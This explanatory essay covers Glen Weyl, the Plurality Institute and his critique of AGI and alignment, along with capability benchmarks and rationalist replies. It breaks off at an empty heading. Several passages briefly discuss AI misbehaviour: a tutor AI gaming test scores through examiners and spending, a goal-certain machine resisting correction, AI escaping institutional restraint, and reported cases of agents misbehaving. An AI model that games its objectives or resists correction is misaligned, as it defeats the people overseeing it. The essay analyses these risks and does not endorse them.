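# The Plurality Institute and Glen Weyl's critique of AGI-centred AI development

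## Who is Glen Weyl, and what is the Plurality Institute?

E. Glen Weyl (born 1985) is an American economist at Microsoft Research. He co-founded and chairs the Plurality Institute, a small San Francisco nonprofit for researchers who build tools to help people with different values work together. Since 2019 he has argued, alone and with co-authors, that technology should not be left to a narrow group of experts and that computing should not aim to build machines that match and replace people.

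### AGI, alignment and plurality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Weyl objects both to the aim of building machines that run without people and to measuring them by how well they outperform people at their jobs.

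AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, or goals that are good for people. These two aims can conflict, because a system that does what its owner intends can still harm everyone else.

Weyl and Audrey Tang, a free-software programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, use the term "plurality" for the view that social diversity is a resource and that technology should support cooperation across it. In *Technology for Collaborative Diversity*, they place it between "techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance". The word also contrasts with "singularity", the imagined point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. RadicalxChange's *Participatory governance for the age of AI* uses "singularity" for a future in which AI makes human contribution obsolete, and "plurality" for one in which people stay in control.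 The term is also a pun on the Mandarin word 數位, which means both "digital" and "plural", according to the preface to Weyl and Tang's book, which appears in Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality*.

Plural technologies are the tools that go with this view. The Plurality Institute's *Cooperate Across Difference* gives varied examples: Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's statements and can see where divided groups agree; Gitcoin, which distributes matching funds to community projects; and the Portals Policing Project, which connected strangers in different cities by video to talk about the police.

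### From "Radical Markets" to plurality

Weyl finished at the top of his Princeton class in 2007 and earned a doctorate in economics a year later, according to Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl*. He held posts at Harvard and the University of Chicago before he joined Microsoft. Much of his early public work was in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for votes, auctions and markets so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good collective result.

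*Radical Markets* (2018), which he wrote with the law professor Eric Posner, applied that approach to politics and property. It proposed quadratic voting, in which every voter gets the same budget of credits and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single issue, or five votes on each of four issues. People can show how much they care about an issue, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last. Under another proposal, owners would declare a price for what they own, pay a tax on that price, and have to sell to anyone who offers it.

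A third mechanism, quadratic funding, came out the same year in a paper with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Zoë Hitzig. It decides how a matching fund should top up small donations. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the root is 10, the square is 100, and the fund adds nothing. (Real funds run out of money, so in practice organisers scale the matches down.)

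Within a year or so Weyl was criticising the style of thinking that produces schemes like these. The archive in RadicalxChange's *Read and watch* lists essays from 2019 in which he said he was not a capitalist, a statist, a nationalist or a technocrat. By technocracy he means leaving most policy and design to experts trained in formal methods, with the public judging only the outcomes. A mechanism designer is a very clear example of such an expert. The archive also lists his 2020 essay "Why I Am Not a Market Radical", in which he rejects a label that readers might well have given him because of his own book.

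RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl had started after the book, made a related criticism in 2022. It conceded that the premises of the early ideas "were often too individualistic" and that its research had depended on a handful of people. The quadratic funding formula, for example, is individualistic because it treats all donors as strangers to one another. If the 100 people who give $1 each all work for the same firm and have agreed to do it, they still collect the $9,900, although the match was meant to help people who could not easily coordinate. RadicalxChange proposed reducing the match for donors who already belong to the same groups, and recording those memberships in digital tokens that their holders cannot sell or give away. Unlike the simple formula, this requires somebody to keep a record of who belongs to what.

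The foundation also renamed quadratic voting as plural voting, quadratic funding as plural funding, and the property scheme as plural ownership. So Weyl's circle kept the mechanisms of 2018, but changed the assumptions about people behind them and put more weight on who gets to design them. Weyl credited others for much of this. In *Why I am a pluralist*, which RadicalxChange published in 2022, he wrote that he had learned most from three fellow board members: Tang, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the artist Christopher Kulendran Thomas.

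His criticism of AI developed alongside this turn, and he wrote much of it with other people. In 2018, he and four other researchers, including Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who has also worked at Microsoft for many years, asked whether society should treat data as labour. In 2020, Weyl and Lanier criticised the idea of AI itself in an essay for *Wired*. "How AI Fails Us", a 2021 paper he wrote with six co-authors, broadened this criticism. The same year, a quarrel with the rationalist community, whose blogs hosted much early thinking on AI alignment, led him to publish "Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism". His latest project is "reverse alignment", which means preparing institutions, norms and skills for AI. Scully (2026), in *On Reverse Alignment*, credits him with proposing that agenda and gathering the people behind it.

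### Three organisations with similar names

Weyl's ideas have three main institutional homes, and outsiders easily mix them up.

| Body | What it is | Weyl's role | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadicalxChange Foundation | Nonprofit, founded 2018; local chapters and field trials | Founder, board member | Jess Scully |
| Plurality Institute | Nonprofit, formed 2022; hub for researchers | Co-founder, chair | Rose Bloomin |
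| Plural Technology Collaboratory | Research group inside Microsoft | Founder, research lead | Weyl |

RadicalxChange is the most public of them. It has chapters in more than thirty cities and runs deliberations and voting trials with governments and community groups. When it appointed Scully, a former deputy lord mayor of Sydney, as executive director, its board included Buterin, Tang and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Allen had recently left it (RadicalxChange, 2025).

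The Collaboratory differs in that it belongs to a company. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* describes it as a "Special Project" on generative models, virtual reality and blockchains, and on how such tools might extend pluralism as they disrupt religion, politics, the economy and culture. Microsoft names RadicalxChange and the Plurality Institute among the group's outside collaborators.

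### The Plurality Institute

The Plurality Institute was formed in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Plurality Institute*, and has been tax-exempt since February 2023, according to NonprofitScan's *Plurality Institute*. Most of Weyl's writing against AGI, including "How AI Fails Us", predates it. The mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Plurality Institute* commits the institute to technologies that "upgrade democracy and support human cooperation at scale" and does not mention AGI. Reading the critique as the institute's official position would therefore be a mistake.

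However, the institute's website has listed five steering committee members, and four of them helped write "How AI Fails Us": Allen, Weyl, the sociologist James Evans and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. The fifth is Tang.

Rose Bloomin, who earlier ran a fundraising platform for people experiencing homelessness, is the executive director, and Foresight Institute's *Rose Bloomin* also names her as a co-founder. The legal officers in the 2023 tax filing, which appears in Intellispect's *Plurality Institute*, are Weyl as chief executive at two hours a week, Malcolm Handley as secretary and David Bloomin as treasurer, all unpaid. Cause IQ records no full-time employees.

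In 2023, the institute received $335,235 and spent $88,710, including $15,731 on conferences and $8,137 on travel. Nearly all the revenue came from contributions, of which $257,750 was not in cash. For 2024, Impala's *Plurality Institute* gives revenue of about $667,000 and a budget of about $300,000. These 2024 figures deserve some caution because Impala's machine-written summary mistakes the institute for a biology charity, apparently because of a misplaced classification code. Impala lists three sources of grants in 2025: RadicalxChange, the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technology) and the American Online Giving Foundation, which passes on other people's donations.

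With that money, the institute mostly brings people together. It has run an annual three-day conference, symposia and online workshops, and it gives micro-grants for early prototypes. Plurality Institute's *We’re a hub for the plurality research community* also describes the institute's own projects. The LLM Map catalogues more than 70 tools that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to improve public discussion. OpenBallot lets voters compare recommendations from people and groups they trust for each item on a ballot. BridgingBot, one of the institute's main projects, is an AI moderator for social media that the institute tested in a randomised trial. BridgingBot's backers include Google.org and Jigsaw, both parts of Google, which is itself building some of the most capable AI models.

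When RadicalxChange now calls itself "the home of the movement that Plurality extended", it is referring to the book *Plurality*, so the line is not evidence that it has absorbed the Plurality Institute. A fuller version on its main site traces RadicalxChange's origins to the ideas in *Radical Markets* and *Plurality*, and claims that it remains the home of the movement "those books started".

Other evidence also suggests that the institute is still active and separate from RadicalxChange. RadicalxChange gave the institute a grant in 2025, which only makes sense if they were two bodies, and RadicalxChange's archive for 2026 lists no merger. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Plurality Institute*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks the institute as active. Noema's *E. Glen Weyl*, a biography beside an essay from July 2026, still lists the institute and RadicalxChange separately.

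It is harder to tell how busy the institute is at the end of 2026. The spring events on its homepage were other organisations' conferences, such as a privacy-law summit in Washington and the Code for America meeting in Chicago. The institute probably still exists as a small, separate legal entity, and RadicalxChange probably now does more of the visible work.

### The openly written book

*Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* came out in April 2024 under the names of Weyl, Tang and "the Plurality Community". They wrote it on GitHub, a site where programmers store shared code and propose changes to it. Anyone could suggest an edit, and volunteers translated the text. Anyone may copy the book without giving credit. In *About the Authors*, Weyl and Tang say that dozens of other contributors did "most of the total work".

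The project was also meant to try out the book's ideas about governance. Microsoft Research announced that Weyl and Tang would use it to launch Gov4git, a voting tool for projects on GitHub. According to the Plurality project's wiki, contributors hold credits that they can spend to push a task up the list of priorities. A version of quadratic funding tops up their bids, so a task with many small backers can outrank one with a single large backer. The list is public, and bounties draw contributors towards the tasks at the top. Contributors also spend credits to approve or reject proposed changes to the text.

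Microsoft Research calls the result the world's first fully open-source, democratically governed book. "Open-source" is fair, but "democratically governed" needs qualification because Tang and Weyl began with final control over the text. The Plurality project's documentation names them as the first maintainers and describes a plan to decentralise that control gradually, with a further handover after the printing of physical copies. According to the wiki, the matching funds, which helped to rank the work, were also expected to come from the largest holders of credits, "such as E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang".

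### The Microsoft connection

Weyl works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, whose declared purpose is to build AGI. According to the Ash Center, a Harvard research centre where he is a senior adviser, he once led strategy on blockchain technology in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Technology Officer. Saxton, a speakers' agency, writes in *E. Glen Weyl* that he sat on the leadership team of that office, which "led the relationship with OpenAI". This is advertising copy, and it does not describe any part he himself played in that relationship.

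"How AI Fails Us" discloses the Microsoft link. In arguing against AGI, Weyl opposes one of his employer's largest investments, which a company advocate would be unlikely to do. But Microsoft also earns a great deal from software it markets as help for workers, and a case for AI that assists people suits that business.

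## Why do Weyl and his co-authors reject AGI as a goal?

Weyl makes his case against AGI mainly in two texts. In 2020, he and Lanier argued that talk of artificial intelligence hides the people whose work makes the software useful. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021) argued that pursuing machines that outperform people harms workers and concentrates power.

### The "Wired" essay

WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* starts from the worry, common at the time, that China would win the AI race because it could collect data without privacy rules and direct resources centrally. Lanier and Weyl reply that the West's real weakness might be the idea of AI itself.

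Weyl and his co-authors begin by arguing that the term "AI" does not name any particular technique. It covers whatever tasks people happen to regard as intelligent, whereas "nanotechnology" groups technologies by their size. For example, companies used to call software that altered faces in pictures "image processing", and later began to call it AI. The linguist Bender (2026) makes much the same point in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

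Lanier and Weyl thought that anything people call AI could also be described as the work of the many people who contributed to it. When a program learns to tell cats from dogs, for example, you can say that a machine has learned to see, or that many people supplied examples and together defined the visual difference between cats and dogs for the first time.

The choice of description affects who gets the money. If the machine did the work, its owners can keep the proceeds, but if thousands of people did, they have a claim too. Lanier had already made this argument about translators, whose past translations feed translation software. In *The Myth Of AI*, he compares them to people who build pyramids for a god while an elite on the ground collects the benefits.

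From this, Lanier and Weyl concluded that AI is an ideology, the belief that technology designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace much of humanity. They called such a replacement "a mirage". They compared the belief to technocracy, which Weyl had attacked in an essay the year before, and to centrally planned socialism, because both would replace most people's judgment with a small elite's systems.

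They apply the same argument to China. They were not surprised that the Chinese Communist Party liked AI, because the idea suited its ideology. They thought China's main advantage was its large workforce of data labellers rather than its surveillance, so they thought the West would gain more by recognising and paying people for that kind of work than by giving up privacy.

The essay gives two reasons for rejecting the ideology. The "humanist" objection is that people have a special place in the world and are the source of the value on which AI depends. The "pluralist" objection is that no intelligence, human or machine, is truly autonomous, because other people supply the setting that gives its achievements meaning. You can accept either without the other. Benchmark results could not refute the humanist objection, because it is a claim about values.

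The pluralist objection has had more influence on later work. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is less like an intelligent agent than like earlier inventions that let people use what others have learned. James Evans co-wrote both this paper and "How AI Fails Us".

### What does dependence on people prove?

Lanier and Weyl were right that most AI systems learn from what people have made, but this does not show that the systems cannot act autonomously. A surgeon learns from teachers, textbooks and patients, and can still operate without those teachers present. Similarly, a model that learned from human writing may be able to finish a job without human help.

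The system's dependence on the people it learned from may show that its makers owe those people something. That argument does not rely on the claim that replacement is a mirage, and is in tension with it. A translator whose old work helped to train a translation program has a bigger grievance if the program is good enough to take her job.

The pluralist could reply that the dependence continues after training. Siddarth and colleagues similarly argue that working out the best course of action in a complicated situation takes more computing power than any single system has. They give the example of a student choosing courses, where just writing down all the possible preferences over schedules for one semester would take more storage than all the world's computers have. So they argue that an ambitious system will do better if it communicates with others and draws on their capacity.

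This seems right, but it doesn't require the others to be people. A thousand copies of the same model that split up a task are also communicating and cooperating. The argument supports a future that needs people only if people keep contributing something that machines lack, and whether they will is an empirical question.

### The diagnosis in "How AI Fails Us"

The 2021 paper first describes AI, then turns to its effects. Its co-authors included Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social costs. They wrote that they disagreed on many things, so some lines may not reflect Weyl's own view.

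They called their target "actually existing AI", meaning AI as companies fund and build it. The name copies "actually existing socialism", a phrase that separates real socialist states from the socialist ideal. From the stated aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI lab, they drew three shared commitments:

- Human competition: the labs measure progress by whether machines match or beat people.
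- Autonomy: they count it as success when a machine works without human input or oversight.
- Centralization: a small group of engineers ends up controlling the capital and the decisions.

Weyl and his co-authors saw centralization as a result of the other two commitments. If a lab wants credit for what its machine does alone, it has a reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people.

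Weyl and his co-authors had two reasons for not targeting AGI. The term describes an end state, whereas they wanted to criticise what companies were doing at the time. Many of them also thought that AGI was too poorly defined to oppose, and that attacking it would make it look like a meaningful aim. They did not object to the underlying techniques, and they praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at that task, and the predictions help medical researchers do their own work.

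The paper's best-known comparison is with Soviet planning. By its figures, Microsoft put $1 billion into GPT-3 through OpenAI in a single year, and OpenAI had about 150 employees, which works out to nearly $7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues say that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the staff of the state planning agency Gosplan, gives roughly the same ratio. They then rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise of "universal central planning". In their account, Soviet planners failed because they could not absorb local knowledge, and so they pursued narrow targets with disastrous results.

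The ratio shows that a few people were directing a great deal of money, but it is much weaker evidence that AI labs will fail as Gosplan did. Gosplan set targets for a whole economy and had no competitors, whereas OpenAI was building a product that customers could turn down and rivals could try to beat.

### The economic and political evidence

Much of the paper's economic evidence comes from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo. In their account, new technology displaces workers from existing tasks and also creates new tasks for them. In the United States, these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987. After that, displacement sped up, new tasks appeared more slowly, and workers' share of national income fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation explained 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

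In 2021, this was good evidence that automation can leave many workers worse off, but it was weaker evidence about AI. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledged that this automation mostly did not use tools that people now call AI, although they traced it to robotics research that grew out of an earlier wave of AI.

Their political evidence has a similar gap. They point to Facebook, where software that maximised engagement helped to fuel genocide in Myanmar. They blame not only the profit motive but also the habit of reducing a complicated aim to a number and telling a machine to maximise it, since clicks and engagement are poor measures even of long-run profit. This account is plausible, but a system that ranks posts is not an attempt at general intelligence, and a company could give up on AGI and still run one.

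The paper also argues that if the West and China race to build centralised AI, both will end up giving a technical elite unaccountable power over things like jobs and loans. On this view, a Western victory would not settle the political question the race is supposed to be about.

### Is near-human performance the worst place to aim?

In a footnote to the paper, Siddarth and colleagues suggest that the benefits of automation follow a path similar to the "uncanny valley". People like animated characters more as they become more lifelike, until the characters look almost human and suddenly seem creepy.

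Weyl and his co-authors argue that improving a machine that is far worse than people at a task does no harm, because the machine does not compete with them. They say the same about a machine that is far better than people, presumably because it has already taken over the task and further improvements displace nobody. They see the harm between these extremes, where employers replace people with machines that are only slightly better or cheaper.

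Suppose a worker costs a firm $30 an hour, and her next-best job pays $20. A machine that does the same work for $28 saves the firm $2 but costs her $10, so together they are $8 worse off. If the machine cost $5, the firm would save $25, which is more than she loses. In a perfect labour market, she would have an equally good job to go to and would lose nothing. The footnote's argument depends on flaws in real labour markets, such as taxes that favour machines over staff and employers with the power to set wages.

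Weyl and his co-authors conclude that trying to surpass people across many skills means aiming at the least productive range. I think this only partly follows, because the footnote shows that it would be bad to stop in that range, not that it would be bad to pass through it. If machines go from slightly better than people to far better within a few years, the wasteful period is short, although the workers who lose their jobs are still harmed. The footnote's example also covers only one task. AGI would cover most tasks at once, so the worker in the example might not find a $20 job either. She could then be worse off even while the economy produced much more.

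### How have the predictions fared?

Lanier and Weyl's claim that replacement is a mirage looks much weaker than it did in 2020. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are only one kind of work, and Lanier and Weyl were talking about replacing much of humanity, but such a large rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with calling replacement a mirage.

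METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found a similar trend in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and doubled about every 3.6 months.

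The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation he tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Everyday work also seems harder for AI than the tests are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. This gives some support to the pluralist objection, since much of the mess in a real job comes from other people and what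 they want.

Lanier and Weyl also thought that learning without human data suited only narrow problems. Recent progress partly tests this claim. Today's models first learn from human writing, but developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. When a computer can check the answers, people don't have to supply examples of good ones.

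Mathematics suits this method, and the results go well beyond what "narrow" suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

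Outside such fields, progress has been less even. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. In METR's November tests, some of which called for judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lanier and Weyl were therefore right that there was a limit, but wrong about where it was. It depends more on whether a computer can check the answer than on how deep the problem is, and even very deep problems can be checkable.

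### Do people and AI do better together?

Lanier and Weyl also predicted that human teams using AI would usually beat AI alone. The Riemann proof fits this prediction fairly well. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI's manuscripts fit it less well, because the model worked on most of the problems from a single prompt.

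*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 controlled experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81% right and the AI got 73%, but together they got 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% and people got 55%, but together they got only 69%. People who are better at a task seem to know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, while those who are worse at it often overrule the AI when it is right. People and AI together also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

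A trial with doctors found the same problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

These experiments mostly used older AI, and many only let a person accept or reject a machine's suggestion. Lanier and Weyl had in mind groups of people working with AI, which few studies have tested. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) came closer by studying 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who worked alone or in pairs. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce top-rated ideas. However, the study did not test AI alone, so its results don't show whether the people were still needed.

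The prediction is wrong as a general rule. People improve on AI when they know or can do something that it cannot, and this is true of fewer tasks as AI gets better. For now, METR's results suggest that people still add a good deal when deciding what is worth doing or whether a result is useful.

### Concentrated power and unpaid data

The claims about power have held up better than the claims about what machines could do. OpenAI produced its mathematical results with a model that outsiders could not use. Anthropic has also withheld evidence about how much AI speeds up its own research. It let METR examine internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

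That study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. If so, a company with a strong private model can use it to build the next one sooner, and the public has to rely on the company to learn how fast this is happening. Weyl and his co-authors worried about a small group directing a lot of capital, but they did not discuss how such a group's lead could help it get further ahead, which is arguably worse.

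It is less clear that Weyl and his co-authors were right to blame centralization on the wish to build autonomous machines that outperform people. Training a large model is very expensive whatever its purpose, and a company that wanted only to build assistants for human workers would face much the same costs. Giving up on AGI might therefore leave most of the centralization in place.

The complaint about unpaid data also still holds, and better AI makes it more pressing because there is more money to share and more contributors stand to lose work. Even the Riemann proof relied on other people's work. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and it builds on Mathlib, a mathematics library that a large community wrote over many years. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community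 as declaring "full confidence" in the proof.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to measure how much credit people deserve for a model's skill. When a model improves by checking its own attempts, it learns from examples that no particular person supplied, although it could not have started without human writing. Any scheme for paying contributors, including the "data dignity" that Lanier and Weyl favour, would need a rule for how much of the model's later skill to credit to human writers.

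## What do they say about AI safety and alignment, and what is the reply?

Weyl and his co-authors have mostly argued that alignment researchers ask the wrong question. They think making a very powerful AI pursue good goals matters less than stopping a small group from holding that much power. Alignment researchers reply that somebody may build such an AI anyway, and its goals will then matter enormously. Weyl has since moved somewhat closer to their position, and by 2026 he was calling alignment one side of a two-sided problem.

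### What formal systems leave out

Weyl originally argued, in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), that every formal model has to leave things out, just as a map that showed everything would be as large as the country. He said the experts who build a model usually have similar backgrounds, so they tend to overlook the same things. If the public can only judge the results, nobody corrects the mistake until a disaster has happened.

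One of Weyl's examples comes from economics. In the mid-twentieth century, economists used the past relationship between unemployment and inflation to guide government policy. Businesses learned to anticipate the policy and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s unemployment and inflation were both high. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it.

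Weyl thought AI alignment would fail for similar reasons. An AI is a formal system, and a small group builds it according to its own idea of what is good and its ability to write that idea down. If the group's formal language will always leave out something essential, working harder within that language cannot solve the problem. He therefore called alignment "inherently insoluble on the terms in which it has been posed".

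This argument fits the thought experiments of the time better than the AI that came later. Chatbot developers take a model that has already learned from human writing and train it with people's ratings and guidelines in ordinary language, rather than a formal definition of the good, so it can respond to considerations that nobody thought to list. But a few companies still choose the raters and write the guidelines, so Weyl's complaint about narrow groups still applies, though his complaint about formal language is weaker.

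### Legibility and the genius dictator

Weyl didn't want experts to stop designing things. He wanted them to balance three qualities:

- Optimality: how well a system performs by the standards of its own model.
- Fidelity: how closely the model matches the world.
- Legibility: how far people outside the technical community can understand, criticise and rework the system.

These qualities can conflict. For instance, a government selling radio spectrum licences can let companies bid on packages, because a licence for one city may be worth more to a company that also gets the neighbouring one. In theory, such an auction can work better than a simple list of prices, but few outsiders can tell when it is going wrong. Weyl thinks designers should often give up some optimality so that outsiders can find the mistakes. He also doubts that anyone can reduce legibility to a formula, noting that one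 formal definition makes chess obvious to play and an ordinary conversation extremely complicated.

Applied to AI, this means people who deal with a system should know its goals and how it tends to fail. Weyl thought most alignment researchers neglected this, and that researchers in human–computer interaction took it much more seriously.

He then compared alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", the question of how a country could make sure that a brilliant dictator served the public. Most supporters of democracy would reject the question because they don't want a dictator. They would judge a dictator's friendliness mainly by how much power she gave away. Similarly, Weyl wants institutions that keep any small group of people or AIs from holding far more power than everyone else. He would object just as much to one family's child ruling the world, so his view doesn't rest on a belief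 that machines are inferior.

The analogy is a good argument against the idea that alignment is enough. If a company has a very capable AI that does exactly what the company wants, it has something like an army that never disobeys, and making the AI more obedient would only make the company more dangerous.

### "Against Autonomy and Alignment"

In "How AI Fails Us", Siddarth and colleagues argue that no intelligence is truly autonomous. They cite research on early humans, who improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they had learned. They also think that results in the theory of computation have misled people about general intelligence. With unlimited time, one general-purpose machine can do any computation, but when time is short a specialised design may do vastly better.

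For these reasons they doubt the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Their conclusion doesn't follow even if intelligence is social, because people can use social skill for bad ends, as con artists do.

Their argument from Goodhart's law is better. Developers might reward an AI tutor for raising test scores. If the tutor can only choose the next exercise, it has few ways to raise scores without teaching anything, but it has many if it can also pick the test, write to the examiners and spend money. Siddarth and colleagues think the danger comes mainly from systems that pursue ambitious goals on their own, with few limits on time or reach. They accuse the AI field of trying to build the systems it considers most dangerous in the long run. They prefer limited systems that work closely with the people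 around them.

A narrow task is not enough of a limit, though. Facebook's ranking software had one, and that did not prevent the harm in Myanmar. People there could see what was happening early on but had no good way to make the company act.

Siddarth and colleagues credit some safety researchers with similar ideas, above all the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He proposes that machines should stay uncertain about what people want and keep checking with them. Such a machine can learn from correction, which a machine certain of its goal has a reason to resist. Siddarth and colleagues say this gives up much of the autonomy that AI labs want. They would go further, because people are often uncertain about their own goals and work them out by talking to one another.

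They think safety work as a whole helps by exposing flaws in the labs' approach and attracting people who may come to question that approach, but that it can also make the labs look responsible while they carry on as before. They think it cannot fix the underlying problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy could not have fixed the injustice of pre-revolutionary France. The two camps were already talking, however, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance.

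### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the 2019 essay in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021). He complained that Weyl's "technocracy" treats five separate questions as one: whether change comes from above or below, whether rules or human judgment decide, how democratic the government is, whether experts or the public have more say, and whether planners consult the people they affect. A policy can look technocratic on one question but not on the others. For example, the architect of Brasília, one of Weyl's main cases of technocratic failure, never tested his plan against an alternative, as a believer in experiments would have done.

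Alexander also listed successes that fit Weyl's description, such as compulsory vaccination and court-ordered school desegregation, which experts imposed despite fierce opposition. He pointed out that a few months before Covid-19, Weyl had included biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that worried effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Alexander credited rough calculation with getting this risk right, which is some reason to take effective altruists seriously about AI.

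His best argument was that formal rules protect people against bias. If politicians draw electoral districts by judgment, they can shape every boundary to favour their party. A short formula might favour one party slightly, but it leaves much less room for bias, and anyone can inspect it. This is a problem for Weyl's argument because a simple rule is often more legible than the judgment of a few people.

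In the best-known reply to the essay, Alexander declined to discuss the section on AI, including its argument about alignment. He wrote that the section was much worse than the rest and that it would be "kinder to everyone involved" to pass over it.

Alexander published Weyl's response as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* in January 2021. Weyl conceded that he had a limited grasp of what rationalists believe. He said that he could hardly oppose formal mechanisms, since he was best known for designing them, and that he had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. He objected to designers who would not justify their work in terms that people who think differently could accept. He also pointed out that desegregation followed decades of activism, so experts could not take all the credit. He addressed AI only by referring readers to the "Wired" essay and to the paper he was writing with Siddarth.

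Alexander was still sceptical about explaining complicated designs to the public. He said he had read Weyl's account of a flawed spectrum auction fairly closely but could not tell whether Weyl or the other experts were right. If an interested and well-educated reader can't judge, making such designs legible may require much more than clear writing.

### What if somebody builds it anyway?

Rationalists on LessWrong responded to the section on AI by pointing out that nobody had planned to align AI with the values of rationalists alone. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, proposed that an AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The rationalists also said that legibility was already one of the field's aims, under names such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

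Both corrections are fair, but the first shows only that alignment researchers had good intentions. Somebody would still have to decide how to work out what humanity wants. One LessWrong writer added that if researchers solved alignment, nobody would need legibility, because people would know what the AI's goals were. But researchers would still need a way to check that they had solved it.

The same writer objected, more seriously, that a superintelligent AI with bad goals would not need to obey human laws. Institutions can restrain rulers and companies because both depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, workers can quit and customers can leave. An AI that did not need human help would not be vulnerable in this way.

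The dictator analogy doesn't answer this. People who reject dictatorship on principle still have good reason to care what a general intends to do if he is about to seize power. Similarly, rejecting the premise of alignment research doesn't make AI safe if companies build it anyway.

Weyl's alternative needs alignment too. A limited AI is only safe if it stays within its limits, and keeping it there is an alignment problem. This is already a practical concern, since by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

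But alignment researchers also need what Weyl is asking for. If a company can get ahead of its rivals by skipping safety work, a good alignment method will not help much unless some institution makes companies use it.

### Audrey Tang's bounded AIs

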